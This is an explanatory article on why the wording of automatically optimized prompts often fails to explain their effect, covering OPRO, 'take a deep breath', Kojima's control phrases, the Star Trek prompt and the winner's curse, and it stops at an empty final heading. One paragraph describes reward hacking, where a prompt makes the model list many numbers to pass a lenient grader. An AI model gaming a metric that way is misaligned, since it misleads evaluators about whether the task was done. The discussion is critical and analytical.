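# Mismatch between the surface meaning of optimized prompts and their effect on model behavior

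## What is an optimized prompt, and how can its wording differ from its effect?

A language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. A prompt is text placed before or around the input the model must handle, such as an instruction before a math problem. An optimized prompt is one that an automatic search picked because it scored well on a metric, usually the share of sample questions the model answered correctly with that prompt.

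Many optimized prompts are written in plain English, but their wording doesn't always explain their effect. A prompt's surface meaning is what a competent human reader would take it to ask for or assert. Its effect is the measured change in the model's behavior compared with no prompt or a different one. If a prompt asks for careful reasoning and accuracy rises, careful reasoning may be the cause, but the wording and the higher accuracy don't establish that. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, set a demanding standard for an ideally interpretable prompt: it describes the task in natural language, explicitly asks for some result or action, and makes it easy to understand why it produced the behavior it did. A reader can check the first two conditions by reading the prompt, but checking the third takes experiments.

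### Tokens, vectors and frozen models

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The software then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that the model learned for that token during training. The model does all its later computation on these vectors, not on letters. In the largest model that Lester and colleagues used, an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5, each embedding has 4,096 numbers.

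Prompting changes a model's input but not its parameters, the numbers set during training. In chat products and in agents (models that work through several steps with tools such as a search engine), developers usually put their standing instructions in a system prompt, which precedes the user's messages and applies to the whole exchange. System prompts are a natural target for optimization. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) searched for better versions of the two system prompts of an agent built on GPT-5.4, one for the part that plans and delegates and one for the part that searches and reports evidence.

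Those were discrete prompts, made of ordinary tokens. A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors that go into the model where token embeddings would go. Gradient descent sets their values through many small adjustments, each in the direction that reduces the error. Five such vectors for the large T5 contain 20,480 adjustable numbers. The vectors need not match the embedding of any real word, as *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of prompting methods, points out.

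A soft prompt has no text to read, so researchers usually interpret it by nearest-neighbor projection, which replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is closest. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) measures closeness by the dot product, so the vector $v_l$ at position $l$ becomes the token $w$ that maximizes $v_l \cdot E_w$, where $E_w$ is that token's embedding. Lester and colleagues used cosine distance instead. Either way, the projection keeps only each vector's nearest token, so many different soft prompts project to the same text.

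### The search loop

The usual name for the search is automatic prompt optimization, and for discrete prompts most versions share one loop. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, describe a simple one called OPRO:

1. Propose. A proposer model, which is itself a language model, receives the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, three sample questions, and a request for a new instruction that scores higher. The program asks eight times and gets eight candidates.
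2. Score. The target model, the one whose behavior the prompt is meant to change, answers a fixed set of sample questions under each candidate. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the set was 3.5 percent of 7,473 training questions, or about 260.
3. Keep the best. The new candidates join the list, and only the top 20 stay in view.
4. Repeat, by default for 200 steps.

Other methods propose or select prompts differently. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) shows the proposer model the questions that were answered incorrectly with the current prompt. *HERO* (2026), a method for tasks where the model writes programs, starts by testing four candidate prompts on the same 50 examples. It replaces the current prompt with the best candidate only if the estimated improvement in accuracy exceeds one percentage point.

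Written out, the search looks for

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s\big(M(p + x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $M$ is the target model, $p + x_i$ is the prompt joined to sample question $i$, $y_i$ is the right answer, and $s$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The words of $p$ enter this expression only through the answers they lead to. No term compares what the prompt asked for with what the model did. If "think carefully" produces hasty answers that happen to be correct, it gets full marks.

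Prompt optimization can also lead to reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the metric instead of doing the intended task. For example, if a grader accepts any output that contains the right number, a prompt that makes the model list dozens of numbers would score very well.

Optimized prompts often read sensibly, even though the score doesn't measure whether they make sense. This is mostly because the proposer model learned from human text and writes the kind of instruction a person might write. The search selects among those instructions, so the winner is likely to be readable whether or not its wording explains its score. Yang and colleagues found that the style of the winning prompts varied a lot with the proposer. With PaLM 2-L as the target model, a search that also used PaLM 2-L as the proposer ended at "Break this down." (79.9 percent on GSM8K), while one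 that used GPT-3.5-turbo ended at a chatty sentence about "a little bit of arithmetic and a logical approach" (78.5 percent).

### Three kinds of mismatch

Some wording in an optimized prompt has no effect. The optimizer selects whole prompts, so a sentence that does nothing can be kept because it appears in the same candidate as a useful one. A whole prompt can also have no effect, if it scored best only because of which questions happened to be sampled.

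Some wording affects a model's accuracy for reasons other than its literal meaning. A sentence may change the length or format of the answers, or the type of document the text resembles, and any of these can affect accuracy. "Take a deep breath", the best-known phrase to come out of OPRO, is a likely example, since a model cannot breathe.

The wording of some optimized prompts describes a different task from the one the model performs. The clear cases are soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors rather than words. Khashabi and colleagues trained soft prompts that made a model classify text, even though the tokens nearest to the prompts' vectors spelled out unrelated sentences.

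A developer can delete wording that has no effect without losing anything. But when wording works for a reason it doesn't state, an editor who tries to improve it based on its meaning may remove whatever made it work. A prompt that reads as a different task is worse than no explanation, because an auditor who trusts it will form a false belief about what the model is doing.

### Tests that tell them apart

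The first thing to establish is that there is an effect to explain. A held-out test measures the prompt on questions that played no part in choosing it. It guards against what statisticians call the winner's curse: every measured score is part quality and part luck, and picking the highest score picks the luck as well. Take 16 prompts that would each get 60 percent in the long run, and try each on its own random set of 16 questions. The best-looking one will show about 80 percent on average. (When all the prompts face the same questions, as they normally do, some of the luck is common to all of them and the distortion is smaller.)

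Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much an optimizer's own scores can overstate a prompt's gain. They tested GEPA, a current optimizer in which a model revises prompts after studying their failures. When GEPA used 16 questions to choose among candidate prompts, its scores showed a gain of 18.8 points on Banking77, a task of sorting bank customers' queries. On 600 held-out questions, the gain was 1.2 points, with a standard error of 1.7. On TREC, a task of identifying the type of a question, the apparent gain of 38.8 points shrank to 19.2, so the prompt did help there. When GEPA used 256 questions to choose, the apparent and held-out gains differed by at most 3 points.

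Small samples can hide differences between prompts as well as create false ones. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two optimized prompts tied at 16 of 24 development questions but differed by 8.34 percentage points on 120 held-out questions, though that gap is only ten questions and is itself a rough estimate. Careful studies therefore use three separate sets of questions to find failures, choose the winning prompt, and report the result. OPRO by default had no separate set for choosing the prompt, and Yang and colleagues report that its training accuracies were often 5 to 20 percent higher than its test accuracies.

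A held-out test is silent about meaning. Gibberish can pass it.

The paraphrase test rewords a prompt while keeping its meaning, then measures the score again. If the prompt's effect comes from its meaning, the score should stay about the same. Yang and colleagues tried three similar instructions with PaLM 2-L on the GSM8K test set. Accuracy was 71.8 percent with "Let's think step by step." and 60.5 percent with "Let's solve the problem together." It was only 49.4 percent with "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", which roughly combines the other two. The test set has 1,319 questions, so chance does not explain a 22-point spread. Something in the wording affects the score beyond the meaning a reader would take from it. The test does not identify what that is, and no paraphrase is exact, so it is better to compare scores across a dozen rewordings than to draw a conclusion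 from one.

Ablation means removing one part of the prompt and measuring what changes. It directly tests whether wording has an effect, but it needs many test questions. Lumer and colleagues found that their optimizer had copied answers to training questions into the prompts, so they scored the prompts with and without this material on 100 held-out tasks. Removing it lowered the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.036, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.021 higher to 0.096 lower. The optimized prompts' entire gain over the starting prompts was 0.083 on the same tasks, so this result alone is compatible with the copied answers having no effect or producing the entire gain. Their case that the material had no effect also rests on a separate experiment. Ablation can also miss redundancy, because if two sentences have the same effect, removing either one changes nothing.

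Removing an instruction from a prompt takes away its meaning but also makes the prompt shorter. To control for length, researchers can replace the instruction with a placebo, which is irrelevant or meaningless text of similar length. If the placebo works as well as the instruction, the instruction's meaning was not needed. If the placebo does worse, meaning may matter, but the placebo might also have hurt performance by distracting the model, so the comparison needs a condition with no prompt.

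Transfer to another model is a looser check. A text's surface meaning is the same whichever model processes it, so an advantage that appears in only one model probably depends on some peculiarity of that model. In Yang and colleagues' measurements with PaLM 2-L, "Let's think step by step." scored 13 points higher than a longer sentence that also asks for step-by-step work and adds that the aim is to be certain of the answer. With another Google model, text-bison, the longer sentence scored about one point higher. The instruction's position also differed between the two models, so the reversal may not be due to the model alone. Even when an advantage transfers, surface meaning may not be the cause, because models that learned from much the same text can share the same quirks. Soft prompts mostly cannot be tested this way because their vectors belong to one model's embedding space, and other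 models have different ones. *RLPrompt* (2022) lists this among their drawbacks.

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the vectors that each layer produces as the model processes text. A researcher can record activations with and without a prompt, take the average difference as a direction, and then add that direction to the activations while the prompt is absent. If the behavior appears, the direction is enough to cause it. This is the only one of the six tests that intervenes on the mechanism, and it requires access to the model's internals. However, a direction named "carefulness" may equally represent "longer answers", and adding a large enough multiple of a direction can produce a behavior through a mechanism that the prompt never used.

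### An invented example

In a made-up example, a search returns the prompt "You are a careful accountant. Show your work," which raises a model's accuracy on arithmetic questions from 60 to 75 percent. If the search used 20 questions, the gain is only three questions, so the first step is to measure it again on, say, 1,000 new ones. If the gain holds, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so 75 percent is clearly different from 60 but not from 73.

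Is it the role, the request for working, or neither? The table gives, for each answer, the accuracies in percent that would support it.

| Prompt | The role did it | The request for working did it | Neither did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no prompt) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| You are a careful accountant. Show your work. | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| You are a careful accountant. | 75 | 60 | 75 |
| Show your work. | 60 | 75 | 75 |
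| You are a careful florist. Show your work. | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| You are a careful accountant. Close the window. | 75 | 60 | 75 |
| The bus was late. Close the window. | 60 | 60 | 75 |

The florist version is included because removing the role sentence removes the occupation, the word "careful" and the role itself all at once. If the florist had also scored 75 and the rest of the role column were unchanged, accountancy would have had nothing to do with the result, which would instead be due to the word "careful" or to having any role at all.

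The last row helps explain the "neither" column, where removing either sentence alone does not lower the score. That could mean that any text ahead of the question helps, or that either sentence can produce the full gain on its own. A score of 75 with two irrelevant sentences suggests the first explanation, while a score of 60 suggests the second. Real results are usually messier than these columns. For example, if each sentence alone gives 60 and the pair gives 75, the sentences work only in combination, and the gain cannot be divided between them.

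Suppose the results match the middle column. The request to show work then raised accuracy, but not necessarily by getting the model to write out its work. Checking this requires reading the answers. If they now contain written-out steps, and accuracy drops back to 60 when the model must give only a number, then "Show your work." raised accuracy by eliciting those steps. If the answers are still bare numbers, it raised accuracy in some other way.

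## Did "take a deep breath" help because of what it says?

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind ran a prompt search in which the highest-scoring instruction they found for grade-school math problems was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." The instruction asks for both a deep breath and step-by-step work. A model can't breathe, so any gain from the first request must have come about in some other way.

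### How the search reached the phrase

Yang and colleagues ran the search with OPRO, using two versions of Google's PaLM 2-L model. The proposer was a version Google had trained to follow instructions, and the target was the pre-trained version, which had learned only to continue text.

At each step, the proposer received a text that the researchers call the meta-prompt. It listed the best instructions so far in ascending order of training accuracy, with each accuracy rounded to a whole number. This order worked better in trials than the reverse, possibly because a model's output is influenced more by the end of its prompt. Each sample question had a placeholder for the new instruction, followed by the correct number with no working.

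The proposer never received the target's answers, so it had no information about whether an instruction had led to more careful reasoning. It could only produce more instructions worded like those with high scores. Feedback on the scores did help. When the proposer wrote 50 instructions at once without it, none of them beat the starting instruction.

That starting instruction was "Let's solve the problem". The run then passed these landmarks:

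| Step | Instruction | Training accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Let's solve the problem | 60.5 |
| 2 | Let's think carefully about the problem and solve it together. | 63.2 |
| 4 | Let's break it down! | 71.3 |
| 5 | Let's calculate our way to the solution! | 73.9 |
| 6 | Let's do the math! | 78.2 |
| 107 | Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | 80.2 |

By step 6, the search had made almost all of its progress. Its instruction at that point, a four-word cheer with no advice on how to solve problems, scored 15 points higher than the step 2 instruction, which does contain some advice.

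The increase from step 6 to step 107 is too small to mean much, because each score comes from only about 260 training questions, which gives an accuracy near 80 percent a standard error of about 2.5 points. The starting instruction's score also varied between experiments. Yang and colleagues report 60.5 percent in this run and 64.4 percent in another with the same target model, presumably on a different sample of questions.

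The figure for step 107 may also be a mistake. The other five accuracies each correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 261, such as 204 for 78.2 percent. No whole number gives 80.2 percent, since 209 correct answers make 80.1 percent and 210 make 80.5. The phrase's score on the test set was also 80.2, so the researchers may have printed the test score twice.

### The test scores

On GSM8K's held-out test questions, the pre-trained PaLM 2-L scored as follows with each instruction:

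| Instruction | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| (no instruction) | 34.0 |
| Let's work together to solve this problem step by step. | 49.4 |
| Let's solve the problem together. | 60.5 |
| Let's solve the problem. | 60.8 |
| Let's think step by step. | 71.8 |
| Let's do the math! | 76.3 |
| Break this down. | 79.9 |
| Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | 80.2 |

The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ questions is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For an accuracy of 80 percent on the 1,319 test questions, that is about 1.1 points. "Take a deep breath" beat "Break this down." by 0.3 points, or four questions, so this test can't show which prompt is better.

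The winner's curse applies to the test scores too, because Yang and colleagues list the instruction with the highest test accuracy for each pairing of a target and a proposer. The bias is probably small. With ten equally good instructions to choose from, it would average at most about 1.7 points.

The phrase did have a real effect on this model. Neither problem undermines the larger gaps, where the phrase scored 8.4 points above "Let's think step by step." and 46 points above no instruction at all. It also beat "Let's think step by step." on two other sets of math questions that were not used in the search. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, it scored 95.3 percent against 85.7. On AQuA, a harder multiple-choice set, it scored 54.3 against 44.9.

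It is unclear how much of that effect came from "take a deep breath". The obvious check is to score "Work on this problem step-by-step." alone, but the list of GSM8K test scores doesn't include it. Its score is hard to predict from its meaning, because sentences containing "step by step" scored 49.4, 71.8 and 80.2 percent. The shortened sentence could have scored almost anywhere in that range.

Mentioning a breath was not necessary, though, since "Break this down." did as well without it. The sentence about arithmetic and logic that GPT-3.5-turbo generated also did about as well, within the noise. Yang and colleagues remark that most of the top instructions don't mention steps and score at least as well as those that do.

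### A command or an opening line?

The position of the phrase suggests an explanation. The researchers gave the pre-trained PaLM 2-L each problem as a question followed by the start of an answer, and "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." was the first sentence of that answer. Although the sentence sounds like something a teacher tells a pupil, here it was part of the text that the model had to continue.

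A model of this kind produces text that is likely to come next, based on the text it was trained on. After a bare question, that may well be just a number, with no intermediate calculations written out. After a sentence that introduces a solution, the likely continuation is a solution with its steps shown. If this is right, the phrase helped because it worked as the opening line of such a solution. A model can't follow an instruction to breathe, but people do write that sort of thing just before they explain something carefully.

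This explanation is an inference, because Yang and colleagues show where the phrase was placed and how the scores changed, but their experiments don't isolate the reason. Some of their other results fit the explanation well. In a separate run, the pre-trained PaLM 2-L proposed instructions for itself. The search started from an empty instruction, which had a training accuracy of 32.2 percent, and "The answer is", which had 33.3 percent. It later found "Here you go:", with 61.3 percent, and "Let's do it:", with 75.1 percent. Neither phrase explains how to solve a math problem, or even mentions one. "Let's do it:" is hard to understand as a useful instruction, but it makes sense as an opening, because those words and the colon usually introduce the work itself. "The answer is" is usually followed immediately by a number, and it scored about as low as the empty instruction.

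This explanation doesn't account for every result. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." also looks like a natural way to begin a worked solution, but it scored only 49.4 percent. It may more often introduce a lesson, in which the next sentence is a question for the pupil, but that is a guess made after seeing the score. Reading the answers would be a better test. If openings matter because they lead the model to write out its working, steps should appear much more often after "Let's do it:" than after "The answer is". Accuracy should also vary much less among openings when only answers with steps are compared.

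### Kojima's control phrases

"Let's think step by step" has a better experimental record than "take a deep breath." In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) proposed the step-by-step phrase as a single prompt for many kinds of reasoning task. They compared 16 phrases on MultiArith, using text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. As in the "take a deep breath" experiment, they put each phrase at the start of the answer. The model continued from there, and they included that continuation in a second prompt to get the final number.

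| Phrase | Kind | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | encourages reasoning | 78.7 |
| First, | encourages reasoning | 77.3 |
| Let's think about this logically. | encourages reasoning | 74.5 |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | encourages reasoning | 70.3 |
| Let's think | encourages reasoning | 57.5 |
| The answer is after the proof. | encourages reasoning | 45.7 |
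| Don't think. Just feel. | misleading | 18.8 |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | misleading | 18.7 |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | misleading | 9.3 |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | irrelevant | 17.5 |
| Abrakadabra! | irrelevant | 15.5 |
| It's a beautiful day. | irrelevant | 13.1 |
| (no phrase) | | 17.7 |

The nine phrases that encourage reasoning scored between 45.7 and 78.7 percent. The seven misleading or irrelevant ones scored between 9.3 and 18.8 percent, which is no real improvement over using no phrase. So for this model and task, the gain depends on which text is in that position. The two-stage procedure can't explain the gain, because the irrelevant phrases went through it too.

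A phrase therefore has to point toward reasoning to help, but among phrases that do, meaning predicts much less about how well they work. Adding a mention of a detective to the best phrase lowered the score by 8 points, and shortening the phrase to "Let's think" lowered it by 21.

"First," came within 1.4 points of the best phrase, although it contains no request. An answer that begins with "First," has to continue with a first step, so the word can produce step-by-step working. This is good evidence for the opening-line explanation, and it comes from a model that did have instruction training.

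The phrase about reaching an incorrect answer contains all the words of the best phrase, and the extra words lowered the score by 60 points. If "think step by step" worked as a trigger regardless of what surrounded it, the addition should have made little difference. But a model that fully followed the instruction would have scored close to zero, and this one scored about the same as with no phrase. The model's output depended on the meaning of the whole sentence, though not in the way a literal reader would expect.

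Results on other tasks suggest that accuracy rose because the model wrote out steps. Adding "Let's think step by step." raised accuracy from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K, and from 0.2 to 57.6 percent on a task of joining the last letters of four words. Accuracy fell slightly, from 72.2 to 69.6 percent, on AddSub, a set of easier arithmetic problems that don't need several steps. It also fell from 68.8 to 64.6 percent on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Kojima and colleagues found the gains on tasks where a model has to compute intermediate results, and mostly in large models. The phrase's surface meaning is therefore a fair rough description of its effect, since it asks for steps and writing them helps with problems that need them.

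### The deep breath as an actual instruction

In *Take a Step Back*, Zheng, Mishra and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind, three of whom had also worked on OPRO, soon tried the deep-breath phrase in a different setting. They used it and "Let's think step by step." as baselines for their own prompting method, on the version of PaLM 2-L that Google had trained to follow instructions. They put "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." before the question, where it reads as a command, and "Let's think step by step." after it. They also ran GPT-4 and Llama2-70B, an open model from Meta, on high-school science questions from the MMLU benchmark. The figures are accuracies in percent.

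| Test and model | No phrase | Let's think step by step | Take a deep breath |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, PaLM 2-L | 75.8 | 84.4 | 82.2 |
| Physics, PaLM 2-L | 66.4 | 65.0 | 65.7 |
| Physics, GPT-4 | 69.4 | 82.9 | 74.4 |
| Physics, Llama2-70B | 51.9 | 59.3 | 60.4 |
| Chemistry, PaLM 2-L | 70.9 | 75.3 | 73.8 |
| Chemistry, GPT-4 | 80.9 | 85.3 | 81.5 |
| Chemistry, Llama2-70B | 55.7 | 64.1 | 63.6 |

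On GSM8K, the benchmark that the search had optimized for, an 8.4-point lead over "Let's think step by step." turned into a 2.2-point deficit. The deficit could be due to chance, but the loss of the lead is much too large for that. Each score is an average of five runs that differed by only about 0.2 points, but all the runs used the same 1,319 questions, so the choice of questions gives each score a standard error of about one point.

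The physics test has only 151 questions and the chemistry test 203, so most differences between the two phrases on those tests could easily be due to chance. The largest difference is 8.5 points, for GPT-4 on physics, where the phrase that doesn't mention a breath did better. Neither phrase helped on TimeQA, which is hard because it requires knowing facts about particular dates. PaLM 2-L scored 41.5 percent there with no phrase and about 41 percent with either one.

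With no added phrase, the instruction-trained PaLM 2-L scored 75.8 percent on GSM8K, while the pre-trained version scored 34.0. The deep-breath phrase raised the first score by 6 points and the second by 46. Models with instruction training often write out a solution without being asked, so an opening line or a command adds much less. Yang and colleagues had seen something similar with text-bison, which Google had also trained to follow instructions. The best instruction their searches found, "Let's work through this problem step-by-step:", raised its score from 56.8 percent with no instruction to 68.5.

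These comparisons change several things at once. One PaLM 2-L model was pre-trained and the other was also instruction-trained, the phrase moved from the answer to before the question, and Zheng and colleagues used a language model to grade the answers. We can't tell from these experiments which change removed the phrase's advantage. But they show that the advantage depended on the setup, and that telling a language model to take a deep breath doesn't generally help.

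### Step-by-step requests on newer models

Simply asking a model to work in steps has since lost most of its value as well. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton School report, tested "Think step by step." on eight models using GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt.

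Of the five models without built-in reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Flash gained the most from the phrase (13.5 percent) and GPT-4o-mini the least (4.4 percent, which was not statistically significant). Even these gains overstate the phrase's effect, because the comparison prompt told the models to answer directly, without any explanation or thinking. When the researchers left out that instruction, many of the models reasoned before answering without being asked, so part of the measured gain exists only because the comparison prompt told them not to.

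The phrase also made some models less consistent. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share of questions answered correctly in all 25 trials fell by 17.2 percent. Meincke and colleagues attribute such losses to extra variability, which causes occasional errors on questions the model would otherwise get right.

The other three were reasoning models, which developers train to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The phrase raised average accuracy by 2.9 percent for o3-mini and 3.1 percent for o4-mini, but lowered it by 3.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also made requests take 20 to 80 percent longer. Meincke and colleagues tried other versions of the step-by-step request and found negligible differences between them, whereas similar-sounding sentences had differed by 22 points with the pre-trained PaLM 2-L. This is probably because exact wording matters less when a model will write out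 its reasoning anyway.

A more recent experiment used a fairer baseline. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, gave four reasoning models the same prompt with and without "think step-by-step", and let them reason in both cases. Two of the tests, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, measure recall of facts, and the third, MATH, consists of competition problems. Each cell gives the percentage score without the phrase, then with it.

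| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.1 → 61.2 | 30.7 → 32.0 | 80.9 → 80.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 55.1 → 56.1 | 28.0 → 28.7 | 85.8 → 84.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.7 → 12.8 | 7.4 → 7.6 | 64.9 → 64.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.8 → 91.5 | 57.0 → 58.1 | 90.4 → 91.6 |

Ma and Hewitt conclude that the phrase helps with recall but not with math, which is true of three of the four models. For GPT-5.2, the strongest of the four, the gain on MATH was statistically significant and slightly larger than either gain on recall. The phrase moved every score by less than 1.5 points.

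Reasoning is still useful. When Ma and Hewitt forced GPT-OSS-20B to skip its reasoning, its accuracy on MATH dropped from 80.9 to 25.9 percent. Olmo lost 14 points, although the smallest model lost nothing. GPT-OSS-20B's 55-point drop is about as large as the gain text-davinci-002 got on MultiArith in 2022 from "Let's think step by step." Developers now train models to write out their reasoning by default, so asking for it adds almost nothing.

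Why the phrase still helps a little with recall is less clear, since remembering a fact doesn't obviously take steps. A second experiment in the same paper suggests that better recall need not come from more thorough reasoning. Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B further on trivia questions, rewarding it for correct answers and correct formatting, and its TriviaQA score rose from 60.1 to 70.0 percent. Its reasoning grew only slightly, from 94 to 107 tokens on average. In many of the cases where the training had corrected a wrong answer, the new reasoning simply reached the right one sooner. The small gain from "think step-by-step" could have a similar source, in which case it wouldn't come from working in steps.

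## Do strange prompts found by search work, or did they win by chance?

The tables in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (Battle and Gollapudi, 2024) don't support its conclusion that "an affinity for Star Trek" can apparently improve a model's mathematical reasoning. The two researchers, at the software company VMware, let language models write and choose their own prompts for grade-school math problems, and one of the winning prompts read like a scene from *Star Trek*. Quartz then told its readers that chatbots do better at math when users tell them to pretend they're on the show.

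### Sixty hand-written prompts and a starship

Battle and Gollapudi originally set out to test whether "positive thinking" in a system message helps. They built each message from an opener (such as "You are an expert mathematician."), a task description (such as "Solve the following math problem.") and a closer. The closers were "This will be fun!", "Take a deep breath and think carefully." and "I really need your help!" Any part could be empty, which gave 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 combinations, including one with no system message.

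They ran all 60 on three open models, Mistral-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama2-70B, with and without a step-by-step format for the answer. The questions were the first 10, 25, 50 or 100 in the GSM8K test set. Four solved examples came before every question, because without them the models didn't answer in a form the scoring program could read.

Without step-by-step reasoning, the wording of the message hardly mattered. Mistral-7B scored the same with all 60 messages when tested on 10 questions, and its score also didn't vary with the message on 25 questions. With reasoning, Llama2-70B scored between 56 and 68 percent on 50 questions, depending on the message, and 60 percent with no message.

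The researchers then had each model optimize a prompt for itself using DSPy, a software library that includes automatic prompt search. The search used questions from the other end of the test set, so none of them were evaluation questions. Each optimized prompt consisted of a system message and opening words for the answer. For Llama2-70B with 50 questions, the search picked a prompt that doesn't mention math. Its system message begins "Command, we need you to plot a course through this turbulence", and its opening words for the answer are "Captain's Log, Stardate [insert date here]".

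### The Star Trek prompt on fresh questions

Battle and Gollapudi call this their highest-scoring optimized prompt. These are the results, in percent, for Llama2-70B on 50 questions. The appendix lists the Star Trek prompt under the same model and number of questions, so the first row must be that prompt.

| System message | Questions used in the search | Evaluation questions |
|---|---|---|
| Star Trek | 66 | 52 |
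| Best of the 60 hand-written messages | 44 | 68 |
| Average of the 60 | not given | 62 |
| Worst of the 60 | not given | 56 |
| None | not given | 60 |

The Star Trek prompt's score of 66 percent, the highest of the 12 optimized prompts, comes from the questions that the search used to choose it. On the evaluation questions, the prompt did worse than no system message and worse than all 60 hand-written combinations.

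This doesn't show that the prompt is harmful. The gap between 52 and 60 percent is four questions out of 50. Even if the two conditions differed on only those four questions, which is the case where the gap would mean the most, all four differences would point the same way by chance one time in eight. The drop from 66 to 52 percent is also unremarkable, since the difference between two scores on separate sets of 50 questions has a standard error of about 10 points. The fair reading is that nobody has shown that this prompt affects accuracy.

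Battle and Gollapudi have a better case at 100 questions, where the optimized prompts held up much better than the hand-written ones:

| Model | Optimized, search questions | Optimized, evaluation questions | Hand-written, search questions | Hand-written, evaluation questions | No message, evaluation questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 43 | 39 | 23 | 43 | 35 |
| Llama2-13B | 40 | 46 | 25 | 47 | 47 |
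| Llama2-70B | 61 | 60 | 39 | 70 | 63 |

The optimized prompts' scores differed by at most 6 points between the two sets, while the hand-written prompts' scores differed by 20 to 31. This pattern is behind Battle's advice, printed in Government Technology, that "nobody should ever attempt to hand-write a prompt again".

Luck in choosing the best hand-written prompt can explain at most a few points of the 31-point difference for Llama2-70B, because that prompt scored only 4 points above the average of the 60. Perhaps the search questions were harder and the optimized prompts worked better on them, or perhaps the two kinds of prompt ran under slightly different conditions. A score on the search questions with no system message would help to settle this, but the tables don't include one. On the evaluation questions, where the tables do include that score, the optimized prompts were steady but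 not reliably better than no message, scoring 4 points above it, 1 below and 3 below.

The content of these steadier prompts is another reason not to read much into their wording. Mistral-7B's prompt says to output "even" or "odd" depending on the sum of two numbers. Llama2-13B's says to solve the equation 2x + 3 = 7. A model that followed either instruction would have got nearly every question wrong, yet both models did about as well with these prompts as with no system message. This is probably because the four solved examples had already established the task, so the system message had little influence. If so, the searches were choosing among prompts that made little difference, and almost any text could have won.

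### The best of 60 equal prompts

It's easy to underestimate how good a lucky prompt can look. Suppose 60 prompts all have a true accuracy of 60 percent, and each gets its own random set of 50 questions. Each score then has a standard error of 6.9 points, and the expected score of the best prompt is approximately

$$p + \kappa_k \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the true accuracy, $n$ is the number of questions, and $\kappa_k$ is the average value of the largest of $k$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. Hu and Tang give $\kappa_4 \approx 1.03$ and $\kappa_{16} \approx 1.77$. For 60 prompts it is about 2.32, so the best one should score about 60 + 2.32 × 6.9 = 76 percent. It would seem to have a 16-point advantage over prompts that are exactly as good.

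Trying more prompts inflates the highest score further, but slowly. Among 1,000 equally good prompts, the highest score would be about 81 percent. Testing each prompt on more questions reduces the inflation more than trying fewer prompts does. With 200 questions each, the highest score among 60 prompts would be about 68 percent.

This calculation doesn't depend on what the prompts say. Among 60 equally good prompts, one about a starship has the same one-in-60 chance of winning as any other. But one of them has to win, and if the proposer model writes varied candidates, the winner will probably be odd in some way. A reader who sees only the winner and its score will naturally try to explain the score by the oddity.

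### Why sharing questions shrinks the spread

Battle and Gollapudi tested all 60 messages on the same 50 questions, rather than a separate set for each. With Llama2-70B, the messages' scores had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, well below the 6.9 in the calculation.

When every prompt is tested on the same $n$ questions, two prompts' scores can differ only because of questions the model answers correctly with one prompt but not the other. If two equally good prompts differ in this way on a share $q$ of the questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of $\sqrt{q/n}$. If each prompt were tested on a separate set of $n$ questions, the standard error would be $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the accuracy of both prompts. With 50 questions, an accuracy of 60 percent and disagreement on a tenth of the questions, using the same questions reduces the standard error from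 9.8 percentage points to 4.5.

A spread of 2.6 points is about what 60 equally good prompts would show if a typical pair differed on three or four questions out of 50. Chance could therefore explain the whole spread, though real differences between the prompts could also contribute.

The published scores allow a small test of whether the best message won by chance. The first 50 questions are also the first half of the 100-question set, so subtracting one count of correct answers from the other gives each message's score on the next 50, assuming the model answered the first 50 the same way in both runs. The best message on the first 50 questions was "Solve the following math problem. I really need your help!", with 68 percent. It scored 68 percent again on the next 50, but those questions were easier, and the average message scored 70. The two worst messages on the first 50 scored 56 percent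 each, 12 points below the best, but on the next 50 they scored 68 and 70.

### Chance gains in current optimizers

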